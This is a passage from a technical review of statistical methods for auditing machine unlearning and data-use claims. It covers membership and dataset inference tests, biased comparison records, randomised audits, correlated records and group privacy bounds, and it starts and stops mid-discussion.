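HC(α) = (number of p-values below α − kα) / √(kα(1 − α))

Donoho and Jin calculate this for every level up to a limit, often one half, and take the largest value.

In the example with ten remaining records, an auditor using only the 5% level would expect 50 significant results by chance and about 60 with the ten records included, which gives a value of 1.4. At the 0.1% level, the auditor would expect one significant result by chance and about 11 with the ten included, which gives a value of nearly 10. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, estimate by simulation that with 1,000 tests the largest value must exceed 4.77 for a 5% false-positive rate, so the test would easily detect the ten records.

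They often recommend a more stable version that skips levels below 1/k. That version would still find the ten records, but a single record could raise the value by at most about 1, and the threshold is 3.17. An auditor worried about one person should therefore use the original version or the largest score.

Higher criticism is most useful when signals are both rare and fairly weak. Donoho and Jin simulated sets of a million scores in which about one in 1,000 had a separation of 2, and higher criticism clearly distinguished these sets from sets with no signal. At a 5% false-positive rate, a test using the mean would detect the signal about 64% of the time, and a test using the largest score about 38%. Donoho and Jin also proved that, for very large sets, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test would, without the auditor knowing how many records carry a signal or how strong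 it is. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and follow bell curves, and that the signals are equally strong.

These tests depend on accurate p-values for extreme scores. With the counting method described earlier, an auditor needs at least 19,999 comparison records to get a p-value as low as 0.005%. With fewer records, the auditor has to assume that scores follow a bell curve even nearly four standard deviations from the average, where real scores often don't.

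### Finding the exposed person, and the price

A set test can show that a deletion failed by detecting a few remaining records, but someone who requested erasure wants to know whether their own record remains. The largest score points to a particular record. Higher criticism may not, because it can detect that some records carry a signal even when there is no way to tell which ones. In the simulation with a million scores, an auditor who listed every score above 4 would get about 23 true members and 32 false alarms, and would miss more than 970 members.

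The set tests also need scores that make the memorised records stand out. A memorised record that is hard to predict can have an ordinary plain loss. An auditor may therefore need LiRA's reference models even for the set test, and training them takes a lot of compute.

Estimates of the compute needed vary because testers can share models between records. Gu and colleagues estimated that LiRA takes about 4.8 GPU-hours per record on CIFAR-10 when the tester trains new models for each one. They cut this by 88% by training only two models per record and testing altered copies of the image, such as rotated ones. Carlini and colleagues instead used the same 256 models for every record, which would take about 26 hours to train at six minutes each, and found little benefit beyond 64 models.

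Auditing a deletion takes more computation, because the auditor has to run unlearning on the reference models as well as train them. For 1,200 records, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much computation as training one reference model, and RULI about 36 times. They think testing individual records may be impractical for large language models. Zhang and colleagues cite this overhead as a reason to test sets of records instead.

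An audit that requires dozens of training runs defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that checking a deletion should not take more computation than retraining. A developer could instead test an unlearning method thoroughly on a small model and then use it on a large one, but that would not show whether the large model had forgotten any particular person's record.

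## The case for checking the comparison records first

Set tests and record tests both need a valid comparison, usually with unseen records. LiRA instead compares different models' outputs on the same record, but those models still have to resemble the one being tested. Supporters of the third view therefore accept neither kind of result as evidence until the auditor has run the same comparison on a model with a known training history and got the right answer.

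### How bias grows with the size of the set

Suppose the comparison records are harder to predict than the suspect records by b standard deviations, for reasons unrelated to training. Because a set test amplifies this difference just as it amplifies a real signal, the earlier formula for power gives the false-positive rate, with b in place of d:

false-positive rate = Φ(√k·b − z)

The table shows the result when b is 0.05, the auditor believes the false-positive rate is 5%, and the comparison average comes from a very large collection.

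| Records tested | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 500 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 72% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

With a stricter threshold, the problem still appears once there are enough records. If the auditor aims for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the actual rate is about 20% at 2,000 records and 97% at 10,000.

A difference of 0.05 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.514, is also hard to detect. An auditor comparing two groups of known non-members would need about 4,900 records in each group to detect it 80% of the time. A check on a few hundred records therefore can't show that the comparison records are good enough for a set test on thousands.

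Bias in the other direction makes the test more likely to miss records that were used. In the earlier worked example, a test of 1,000 used records had 73% power. If the comparison records are 0.05 standard deviations easier to predict than the suspect records, the power drops to 16%, so a company that deleted nothing would usually pass.

### False alarms on data the model never saw

Some early membership tests for language models treated Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as members and later articles as non-members. A score based on each text's least predictable tokens separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7. Maini and colleagues replaced the supposed members with old articles from the held-out part of the Pile, which the Pythia models had never trained on, and kept the newer articles. Because neither group was in the training data, a score that detected membership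 would have had an AUC of about 0.5, but the AUC stayed at about 0.7. The score was separating old articles from new ones. When both groups came from the same period, it did little better than guessing.

An AUC of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. With a gap that large and a large collection of newer articles for comparison, a set test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate would produce a false accusation against the developer about 95% of the time from only 20 unseen articles. Such gaps can come from differences in subject as well as date. In *WildTrace*, Zhang and colleagues found that a test could seem to detect maths problems from the training data only because the non-members came from other subjects.

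The original dataset inference method for image classifiers had appeared to clear honest developers easily. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that this result was flawed because the model representing an honest developer's had trained on the same public pictures that served as comparison records. This overlap made a false alarm less likely.

Szyller and colleagues randomly split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in half. They trained the company's model on one half and an honest developer's model on the other, and took the comparison pictures from the separate test set. With ten of the company's private pictures, the test wrongly flagged the honest model, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. On CIFAR-100 the p-value was about 0.01. The false accusation grew stronger as the company revealed more pictures, and using a larger scoring network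 or more data to train it didn't solve the problem.

This growth points to bias, because random error shrinks as records are added. The cause is less clear. Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on similar data have similar decision boundaries. That could explain why the honest model resembles the company's, but not why it responds differently to two collections of pictures it never saw. An auditor could discover the problem without knowing its cause by running the test on just one honest model.

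The test could also miss real theft. When the thief added small, deliberately misleading changes to the private CIFAR-10 pictures and trained on them, the p-value was about 0.15. Training this way lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 86%.

Tests of single records have a similar weakness. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that they often label unseen records as members when those records closely resemble actual members. A developer accused on the basis of such a test could discredit it by showing how often it mislabels similar records. The same error could cause a company to fail a deletion check after it removed a patient's scan but properly kept similar scans from other patients.

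### How often set tests are right in practice

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) examined whether three set tests could detect that a developer had trained on a benchmark, a standard set of questions for measuring a model's abilities. The tests were tried on 25 language models.

The first test, LLM Dataset Inference, was the weighted combination of scores described earlier. The second, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, generates its own comparison text. The third, CoDeC, uses no comparison records and instead places another record from the same collection before each record, then counts how often this makes the model less confident. An example usually makes a model more confident on unfamiliar material, so frequent drops in confidence suggest the model has already trained on the collection.

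The table shows correct verdicts out of all verdicts. Inconclusive results count as incorrect.

| Test | Pythia on 2,000-document samples of the Pile | OLMo 2 on benchmarks | Medical and Polish models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tested | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |
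| All | 56 of 96 | 34 of 51 | 111 of 188 | 201 of 335 |

LLM Dataset Inference did best on the Pile, where random held-out texts served as comparison records. It raised no false alarms there, and its four errors were all failures to detect web pages that the models had trained on. On OLMo 2, Zarzecki and colleagues compared the training questions of three benchmarks with the same benchmarks' test questions. The method flagged all three sets of training questions at all three model sizes, although the developers had trained on only one set, GSM8K. The false alarms probably arose because a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty, style or construction.

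Some of the other totals are misleading. CoDeC flagged every collection from the Pile, whether or not the models had trained on it, so its 16 correct verdicts there don't show that it can tell used collections from unused ones. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right 13 times out of 15 on OLMo 2, but answering "not used" every time would have been right 12 times.

Better comparison records would not have prevented every error. LLM Dataset Inference missed the training questions of one medical benchmark on all seven medical models, and it often missed the Polish models' fine-tuning data, which had few records to test. Those failures look more like a lack of statistical power.

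### Testing the comparison on a retrained model

Gulati and Wunder make the check a formal first step. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records at a time from either ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) or BookMIA (passages from books). They then retrained each model without 200 of the records, the forget set, and compared those 200 with 300 unseen records. Because the retraining left out the forget set, the AUC should have been about 0.5.

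| Comparison | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| BookMIA, after replacing the comparison records | not tested | 0.523 |

On BookMIA, an auditor using the original comparison would have rejected a perfect deletion. The collection's labels mark whether a passage was probably in a model's *pretraining* data. Gulati and Wunder had drawn the forget set from one label and the comparison records from the other, so the two groups came from different books. When they instead compared the forget set with passages from the same pool that they had never used for fine-tuning, Qwen's AUC moved to 0.523.

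Testing the original model would not have revealed the mismatch. Before fine-tuning, the AUC on BookMIA was about 0.46, close to the figure for ArxivMIA. The gap appeared only after the model was fine-tuned on the retain set, probably because the retain passages resembled the forget set more than they resembled the comparison records. User inference uses the same effect to detect whether a model was trained on a person's writing, even when the texts used for the test weren't in the training data.

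The repair is suggestive but not conclusive, because Gulati and Wunder chose the new comparison records after seeing the failure and did not try them on Llama, where the mismatch was worse.

#### The full audit

Before judging any unlearning method, the auditor retrains the model several times without the forget set, using different random seeds, and averages the AUC. If the average is outside 0.45 to 0.55, the auditor rejects the comparison and gives no verdict on membership. Otherwise, each unlearned model has to meet four criteria.

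- **Membership:** the AUC between the forget set and the comparison records must be between 0.45 and 0.55.
- **Targeted shift:** the forget set's loss must rise by at least half as much as it does under exact retraining. The retain set's loss may move by no more than 20% of that same amount in either direction.
- **Usefulness:** perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, may rise by no more than 10% on either the retain set or other held-out text.
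- **A valid run:** the unlearning must finish without any loss becoming infinite or undefined, or exceeding 20 on a batch of records.

A single model has to meet all four conditions at once. A method passes if its models do this for all three seeds and fails if they do it for none. The result is inconclusive if they do it for only one or two.

Gulati and Wunder also measured how much the forget set's loss changes when nobody has deleted anything. Fine-tuning again on the same data with a different seed moved it by less than 1% of the change from exact retraining. A routine update with 200 new records moved it by 13% on ArxivMIA and 6% on BookMIA. An auditor who compares a model before and after a deletion could therefore mistake a routine update for a small amount of forgetting.

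#### The verdicts

Exact retraining met every criterion for all three seeds on ArxivMIA with Llama. No tested version of the three approximate methods passed. The methods were gradient ascent with training on the retain set, SCRUB, and NPO-RT, which uses a bounded penalty to push the model away from the forget set while training it on the retain set.

Gradient ascent changed the forget set's loss too little at weak settings and damaged the model at strong ones. In one experiment, four of seven settings met the membership criterion on average, but they raised the models' perplexity on the retain set by a factor of between about 13 and 49 million. An auditor who checked only membership would have accepted models that could barely predict text.

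Averages across seeds were misleading too. One gentler setting appeared to meet the shift and usefulness criteria on average, but only one of its three models met both, and none met the membership criterion.

On BookMIA with Qwen, exact retraining met the shift and usefulness criteria, but the original comparison records failed the first check, so Gulati and Wunder gave no overall verdict on any method there. With the replacement records, an aggressive version of gradient ascent had an AUC of 0.501, almost the ideal 0.5, but it failed on targeted shift and usefulness, and two of its three models had collapsed.

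These verdicts apply to small models, three seeds and particular settings, so they don't show that approximate unlearning can't work. The exactly retrained models had fewer records, so they trained for 150 steps instead of 186, and the shorter training may explain some of the difference between them and the original models.

#### How much the first check can catch

The permitted range is wide enough to allow serious bias in a set test. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. If that difference made the forget set look more familiar, a set test on 100 records with a large comparison group would have a false-positive rate of about 55%. Gulati and Wunder designed the range for judging an AUC and describe it as an engineering tolerance. An auditor running a set test would need a much narrower range.

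With 200 forgotten and 300 unseen records, the AUC from one retrained model has a standard error of about 0.026, so the ArxivMIA results of 0.47 could reflect either a small bias or chance. Telling which would take more data. A sample this size easily reveals a mismatch like BookMIA's, but not a difference of 0.05 standard deviations.

One objection to this approach is that a company able to retrain its model could release the retrained version instead. Gulati and Wunder agree that it should when it can afford to. They propose retraining for a limited number of representative requests to validate the audit, then using the audit for the many requests where retraining is too expensive. This assumes that a comparison that works for one forget set also works for the next, and the BookMIA result gives some reason to doubt that.

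### Why outsiders struggle to find valid comparison records

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership tests can't give convincing evidence that a developer trained a model on someone's work. The claimant has to show that the model's behaviour would be unlikely if the developer had left the work out. The direct way is to train many models without the work and count how often the test gives a false alarm. Most claimants can't do this for a large commercial model, because they don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the training.

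The claimant needs to know how often models trained without the disputed work respond unusually to that work. Measuring false alarms on other unseen texts shows only how often this particular model responds unusually to those texts. Suppose half of the models trained without the work happen to predict it well, while all of them predict every comparison text poorly. The measured false-positive rate would be zero, but claimants would falsely accuse half of honest developers.

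Choosing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff makes the two groups more alike. But it limits the test to recent work, which a developer may not have collected even if it used older material from the same source. Stated cutoff dates can also be wrong.

#### Held-back drafts

The drafts in Maini and colleagues' example are valid comparison records only if the author has kept them private. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that even private drafts usually differ from the final version, and that publishing a text changes what other people write.

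In one thought experiment, J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every passage of the Harry Potter books from its model's training data. The published text will still be more familiar to the model than a version about Leo Osborne, because the model has trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites about Harry Potter. Comparing the two versions would wrongly suggest that the developer used the books, even though both versions were equally likely before publication.

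Even a random selection of one person's writing can cause false alarms. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them and divided them into groups. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on one group, then used LLM Dataset Inference to compare two groups that the model had not trained on. With five passages from each post, the p-value was 0.002, although a classifier given only the text could barely tell the groups apart (AUC 0.52). With 10 to 25 passages per post, it fell below 0.001.

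Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in topic between posts. A random split should favour neither group on average, but any one split can leave them uneven. The t-test underestimates this risk because it treats 25 passages from one post as independent records. An auditor could reduce the error by treating each post as a single unit, but would then have far fewer units to test.

#### Synthetic comparison text

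Zhao and colleagues instead generate comparison text with a language model. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect text didn't work, because a classifier could distinguish the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. Their own method has four steps.

1. The auditor cuts the suspect documents into passages of up to 64 tokens, shuffles them and trains a text generator on some of them.
2. The generator reads the beginning of each remaining passage and writes a new ending. The real endings become the suspect records, and the generated ones become the comparison records.
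3. The auditor trains one classifier to distinguish real from generated endings using only the text, and another using the text and the suspect model's membership scores.
4. A t-test checks whether the membership scores improve the classification. If they do, the auditor concludes that the developer used the documents.

The generated endings were much harder to recognise, with an AUC of 0.522. On the blog posts, the method gave p-values of 0.01 for used posts and 0.13 for unused ones. On 16 subsets of the Pile, every used collection had a p-value below 0.05 and every unused one had a p-value above 0.05. The last two steps were necessary because an ordinary t-test on the generated text flagged both used and unused collections.

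The margin was thin, however. Four of the 16 unused collections had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would count as false alarms at the threshold of 0.1 common in this research. The method also assumes that any improvement from adding the membership scores comes from training. But the text classifier is a small network, and a large model's scores may reflect differences in the text that the small network misses. On unused court opinions, for example, adding the scores raised the AUC from 0.514 to 0.539, a bigger gain than on Wikipedia articles the model had trained on, where the AUC rose from 0.560 to 0.568.

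The method also needs a lot of text. Zarzecki and colleagues found that with 2,000 documents per collection, a classifier could distinguish real from generated endings with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. With generators trained on nearly the whole of each collection, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and 23 verdicts were correct. Few deletion requests would cover enough text to train a good generator. Training one would also create a new model that had learned from the records someone wanted erased.

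### Assigning records at random before training

An auditor doesn't need to search for matching records if the training records were chosen at random. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a medical trial. Training on a record is the treatment, and the record's score is the outcome. If each record is included or left out by coin toss, members and non-members differ only by chance and by the effects of training. Finding comparison records afterwards is more like an observational study, where the treated and untreated groups may have differed before treatment.

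The cleanest trial trains a separate model for every coin toss, which takes too much computation for a large model. Tossing coins for many records and training once takes far less, but each record can then affect the others' scores, much as one person's vaccination can protect their neighbours. The estimates remain reliable if no single record changes the model's behaviour much, as Even and colleagues show.

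They also developed ways to correct for differences between the groups when nobody randomised the data, and report that these worked on language models. The auditor must measure every relevant difference, and each kind of record must have had some chance of being in either group. If every old article is a member and every new one is not, no correction can separate the effect of age from the effect of training.

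#### Random strings

Authors can randomise part of their work before publishing it. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model later, the site measures the model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives it could have drawn. If the developer never used the number, it is no more likely than any alternative to have a low loss, so the chance that its loss is among the k lowest of N possible numbers is at most k/N. For a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the site should conclude that the number was used only if its loss is in the lowest 1%.

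This guarantee holds however the developer trained the model, but the number has to be meaningless enough that nobody repeats it elsewhere. The planted marks in Athena also rely on a random choice the user makes before handing over the data.

Some documents already contain suitable strings, such as the long random codes that software generates. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) generates new strings in the same format to serve as comparison records. The format has to match exactly. When the researchers deliberately got the capitalisation wrong, the test gave strong signals for both used and unused data.

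#### A randomised test of unlearning

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) applies random assignment to deletion. It uses an idea from cryptography, framing the evaluation as a game between a developer and an adversary.

1. A random draw splits the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set. The last two are the same size.
2. The developer trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set.
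3. The adversary receives the unlearned model and records from either the forget set or the test set, and guesses which set they came from.

The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "forget set" for records from the forget set and for records from the test set. Tu and colleagues average this difference over every possible split before taking its absolute value. They prove that exact retraining then gives every adversary zero advantage, because each record is in the forget set as often as in the test set, so any bias for or against it cancels out.

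Running every split is impossible, so the evaluation uses two. The second keeps the same retain set but swaps the other two sets. Suppose an adversary guesses "forget set" for 60% of the records in group A and 50% of those in group B, even when the model has trained on neither. After exact retraining, its advantage is 10 percentage points when A is the forget set and −10 when B is, which averages to zero. If incomplete unlearning adds five points for whichever group the model should have forgotten, the results become 15 and −5. Their average is 5, which is the effect of the incomplete unlearning alone.

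The swap is essential. Tu and colleagues prove that when two ordinary random splits overlap, some adversary can have the maximum advantage even against exact retraining. They also warn that simply adjusting an ordinary test so that retraining gets the ideal score can give misleading results for other methods.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the quality score was 1 minus the strongest adversary's advantage. Exact retraining scored 0.993. The best of six approximate methods scored 0.888, and the others scored between 0.57 and 0.71. A model that had not unlearned anything scored 0.587, so some of the methods were no better than doing nothing. A perfect adversary would have brought that model's score down to zero, so the adversaries were weak. The game removes bias from the comparison, but it doesn't make a weak test more sensitive.

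It also evaluates an unlearning method on random forget sets, whereas real requests come from particular people. Someone's unusual records may be harder to forget than a random group of records, as the experiments on strongly memorised images showed.

### Which remedies suit a deletion audit

A company checking its own deletion has advantages over an author with a copyright claim. It knows what it trained on, so it can pick comparison records that it never used from the same source, which is how Gulati and Wunder repaired the BookMIA comparison. It can also retrain a fine-tuned model to confirm that the comparison works, and then use the retrained model for the paired comparison described earlier, which needs no comparison records.

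Comparing with a retrained model also deals with the Harry Potter problem. The retrained model has seen the same reviews and fan sites as the unlearned one, so most of what they learned from other people's writing doesn't show up as a difference between them. The problem is smaller for hospital scans or private emails, which other people rarely discuss in public.

Companies can prepare for deletion requests by holding back a random tenth of each person's records before fine-tuning, so that they already have comparison records from anyone who asks for deletion. The main disadvantage is low statistical power. For a person with 1,000 records, comparing the 900 used ones with the 100 held back is only as powerful as testing 90 records against a known average. The company could combine the differences across many requests, but that would show only whether the batch as a whole was forgotten, not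 whether each person was. The company would also have to keep the held-back records until the audit was over, even though the deletion request covers them too.

Copyright claimants usually come forward after the developer has collected the data, when it is too late to randomise anything. Authors can add random strings to future work, but not to books already in circulation. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest that claimants instead try to extract long passages from the model, since a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance.

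The company has much less of an advantage when a request concerns pretraining data. Retraining a large model to check a comparison may be impractical, so the company would have to rely on records it held back at random, or on tests of the unlearning method with smaller models. Someone who can only query the finished model is in much the same position as the copyright claimant, even if the law entitles them to erasure.

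## Does evidence keep growing as the group gets larger?

The √k rule assumes that scores vary independently and that training on one record does not change another record's score. Most forget sets violate both assumptions, with opposite effects. One person's emails tend to be easy or hard to predict as a group, so each extra email adds less evidence than the rule implies. But training on some of the emails also makes the others easier for the model to predict, which makes the whole collection easier to detect.

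### Noise that the records share

Suppose that every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ. The average of k scores then has a variance of

(1 − ρ)/k + ρ

Adding records shrinks the first term but not the second. Dividing the expected gap d by the standard deviation of the average gives the test statistic

√k·d / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When ρ is zero, this equals √k·d. When ρ is positive, it never exceeds d/√ρ, the value for 1/ρ independent records. If ρ is 0.01, for example, a million records provide no more evidence than 100 independent ones.

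In the earlier worked example, where d is 0.071, a correlation of 0.01 cuts the power at 1,000 records from 73% to about 17%. Adding more records, however many, would raise the power by less than one percentage point. An auditor who overlooked the correlation and kept the usual threshold would flag about 31% of unused sets instead of 5%.

A correlation of 0.01 between records is too small to detect in any one pair, but it has a measurable effect on the averages of groups kept intact. If an auditor takes unseen records in groups of 100, each group from a single source, the standard deviation of the group averages will be about 1.4 times what it would be if the records were independent.

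Some real correlations are far larger. In the user inference experiment on news sites, AUC rose only from 0.62 with one article to 0.68 with 50. If the scores are normally distributed, that rise fits a ρ of about 0.4. At that correlation, AUC levels off at about 0.68, so a thousand articles per site would have done little better than 50.

A shift in scores across all the suspect records does no harm if the comparison records have it too. Subtracting the average score of unseen articles from the same site would remove most of what makes that site easy or hard to predict. The limit on evidence from larger groups comes from noise that the suspect records share with each other but not with the comparison records. Even the paired comparison with a retrained model leaves some of this noise, because random differences between training runs can shift the scores of a whole group of similar records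 together.

Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML*, measured how this kind of correlation changes with the number of records tested. They planted K random records, called canaries, in the training data, tested whether the model appeared to have trained on each one, and averaged the K yes-or-no results. The variance of that average has the same two parts, one that shrinks with K and one that depends on the correlation between results. In a simulation that added Gaussian noise to a sum of random vectors, the correlation fell roughly in proportion to 1/K. If ρ falls in proportion to 1/k, kρ stays constant and the evidence has no ceiling.

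That result is encouraging, but random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, unlike the chapters of a novel. The gains were smaller on trained models, even with canaries chosen to interact as little as possible. Using 16 canaries instead of one cut the number of models the auditor had to train by an average factor of 2.3 for one type of canary and 3.0 for another, while 16 independent answers per model could ideally have cut it by a factor of 16. Correlation explains only part of the shortfall, because each canary also adds randomness to the tests of the others. *UniAud* (2025) reports a similar problem with an image classifier. As its auditors tested more real, correlated images from a single training run, both the AUC and the leakage they could measure fell.

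### Records that make each other easier to detect

Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, separate a record's effect on its own score from its effect on other records' scores. They call these self-influence and cross-influence. For a score based on the loss, the influence of record z′ on the score of record z is approximately proportional to

g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z′)

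where g is the gradient, the direction in which a record pushes the model's parameters, and H describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained model. Cross-influence is large when two records push the parameters the same way.

Whether cross-influence helps an auditor depends on how the records got into the training set. Dagréou and colleagues study audits that include or exclude each record by a separate coin toss. About half of the records similar to the one under test are then in the training set, whether or not that record is. These similar records raise the scores of members and non-members alike, so they add noise without widening the gap between their scores. The model may also learn less from a record when it has already learned from others like it.

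In their experiment, they altered 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to make each one detectable, and compared versions made with and without a penalty for similar internal representations. The penalty cut their measure of interference about tenfold and raised the power on individual images from 11% to 31% at a 5% false-positive rate. Randomly chosen, unaltered images gave a power of 5%, no better than guessing.

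A deletion request is different because all of its records were in the training set before the deletion, and all should be out afterwards. Cross-influence then adds to the signal. If each of the other records raises a record's score by c, the average shift is no longer d but

d + (k − 1)c

Let c be 0.0005, less than 1% of a record's effect on its own score. In a set of 1,000 records, the average shift rises from 0.071 to about 0.57. The table gives the power at a 5% false-positive rate when the auditor knows the non-member average.

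| Records | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.01 and cross-effect of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 13% | 21% |
| 250 | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| 500 | 48% | 16% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 17% | over 99.9% |

For large k, the test statistic in the last column is close to kc/√ρ, so it grows in proportion to k and no longer has an upper limit.

The values of ρ and c are only illustrative, and c is unlikely to stay constant. Once a model has learned a person's signature and habits from 200 emails, it learns less from the next 800.

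How much of this effect an auditor sees also depends on the comparison. Training on a sender's emails also makes the model more familiar with the emails from that sender that the company held back, so subtracting the held-back emails' scores may remove the mutual influence along with the shared noise. Comparing with a model retrained without any of the sender's emails preserves the effect, because that model has learned nothing from them. The same forget set could therefore be easy to detect with one comparison and hard to detect with the other.

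Evidence on how far the influence spreads is mixed. User inference works because the influence reaches a person's unseen texts, but *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) found little spread to unseen data in a translation model with 220 million parameters. The researchers trained the model on about 4.6 million sentence pairs, plus 512 others that they repeated 100 times, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn those 512. This also made similar pairs in the training data less familiar to the model, but barely changed its familiarity with similar pairs it had not been trained on. The result is indirect evidence about how c behaves when a model first learns the data, because the effects of gradient ascent may spread between records differently from those of ordinary training.

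Baluta and colleagues also warn against planting test strings that share a template, such as a common opening phrase. Unlearning one string may make the model less likely to produce the template, and therefore every other string that uses it, so the unlearning method would look more effective than it is.

### What group privacy allows

Differential privacy puts an upper limit on how fast evidence can grow as the group gets larger. Its guarantee uses the same factor of e^ε as the unlearning guarantees described earlier, but applies to adding or removing any one record. Adding k records one at a time multiplies these factors, so the guarantee for the whole group weakens to e^(kε). Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) state this as a lemma called group privacy in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*.

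For example, if ε is 0.01 and a developer is equally likely to have used a record or not, someone guessing which is true can be right at most 50.25% of the time. For a group of 1,000 records that the developer either used or left out together, such as passages from an author's collected works, the limit rises to 99.995%, so the guarantee provides almost no protection for the group.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, express the guarantee as a separation, which makes it easier to compare with the √k rule. A procedure has a guarantee of μ if telling whether it used a record is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of width 1 whose centres are μ apart. They prove that

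- for a group of k records, the guarantee weakens to kμ;
- for k separate releases about the same record, each with its own independent noise and a guarantee of μ, it weakens only to √k·μ.

How fast the evidence grows depends on whether the records share the same noise. Suppose a company publishes one total with Gaussian noise, and each record shifts that total by μ standard deviations of the noise. Then k records shift it by kμ standard deviations, because the noise is added only once. If each record instead affects a different published figure with its own independent noise, the best test combines the k small signals into one of strength √k·μ.

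Most training sets fall somewhere between these cases. Picture each record's effect on the model as an arrow of length μ, with equal noise in every direction. If s is the cosine of the angle between any two arrows, the combined arrow has a length of

μ·√(k(1 + (k − 1)s))

The limit on the evidence is √k·μ when the arrows are perpendicular (s = 0) and kμ when they are parallel (s = 1). Similarity between records therefore raises the limit, while correlated noise in their scores reduces the evidence available from a simple average. The limit applies to the best possible test, and an auditor who sees only the average loss may get much less evidence.

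Jagielski and colleagues used groups to audit private training. They inserted k copies of one specially designed record, trained 500 models with the copies and 500 without, and measured how often a test classified the copies as present in each set of models. The logarithm of the ratio between these two rates, after allowing for chance, is a lower bound on kε, so they divided it by k to get a lower bound on ε.

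Because of the division by k, adding copies lowers the ε an audit can show unless the evidence grows at least in proportion to k. With 500 models of each kind and 99% confidence, even perfect detection can show an ε of at most 4.54 with one copy and about 0.57 with eight. For a small network trained on shopping records with a claimed ε of 4, the audit measured 0.46, compared with 0.04 for an ordinary membership test. The audit was run with one, two, four and eight copies and the best result was reported, so these figures do not show how quickly the evidence grew.

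Group privacy loosens the privacy bound from ε to kε for a group of k records, whether they are copies of one record or a fixed set of different records. Pillutla and colleagues point out that copies become easier to detect as their number grows. In a group of different records, each one is no easier to detect than it would be alone.

### Ten deletions at once

An experiment by Chen and colleagues seems to show that evidence shrinks as the group grows. Their attacker can query a model before and after a deletion. The attacker trains a classifier on similar pairs of models, then uses it to predict from the two outputs for a record whether that record was among those removed.

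This attack had an AUC of 0.972 against a logistic regression model when the developer deleted one record and retrained. When the developer deleted ten randomly chosen records at once, or 0.2% of the training set, the AUC for individual records fell to 0.842. Chen and colleagues explain that each record can be harder to detect in a group because all of the deletions contribute to the change in the model.

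That AUC measures how well the attacker can judge one record, while a set test combines the evidence from all ten. If the scores follow bell curves, the two AUCs correspond to separations of about 2.7 and 1.4, so each record's signal roughly halved. Averaging ten independent scores would raise the separation to about 4.5, for an AUC of about 0.999. The set of ten would be easier to detect than the single deletion as long as the correlation between scores stayed below about 0.19.

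The hiding effect may also be smaller than it looks. When the developer deleted ten records and added ten new ones at the same time, the AUC was 0.940, even though the additions should have hidden each deletion better. The researchers chose the deleted records at random, so the experiment gives little evidence about sets of similar records.

### One writer's images and sixteen copies

*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) comes closer to a set test on a deletion. Its experiment uses a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For each deletion request, the developer trains the model for a few more steps on the retain set while adding noise. The amount of noise comes from a proof that the released model is hard to tell apart from one that never used the deleted records. The certified limit on the separation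 between these two models was 0.296, which caps the AUC of any test at about 0.58.

The researchers ran the whole process 1,024 times with a target's images in the training set and 1,024 times without them. The target was either a real writer with 101 images or an artificial one with 16 copies of a mislabelled image. One attack averages the model's loss over all the target's images, as a set test does, and the other uses the model's parameters directly. The table includes runs in which the developer split the target's deletion into eight requests and treated them as unrelated.

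| Target | Requests | AUC from the loss | AUC from the parameters | Estimated separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real writer, 101 images | 1 | 0.516 | 0.494 | −0.02 |
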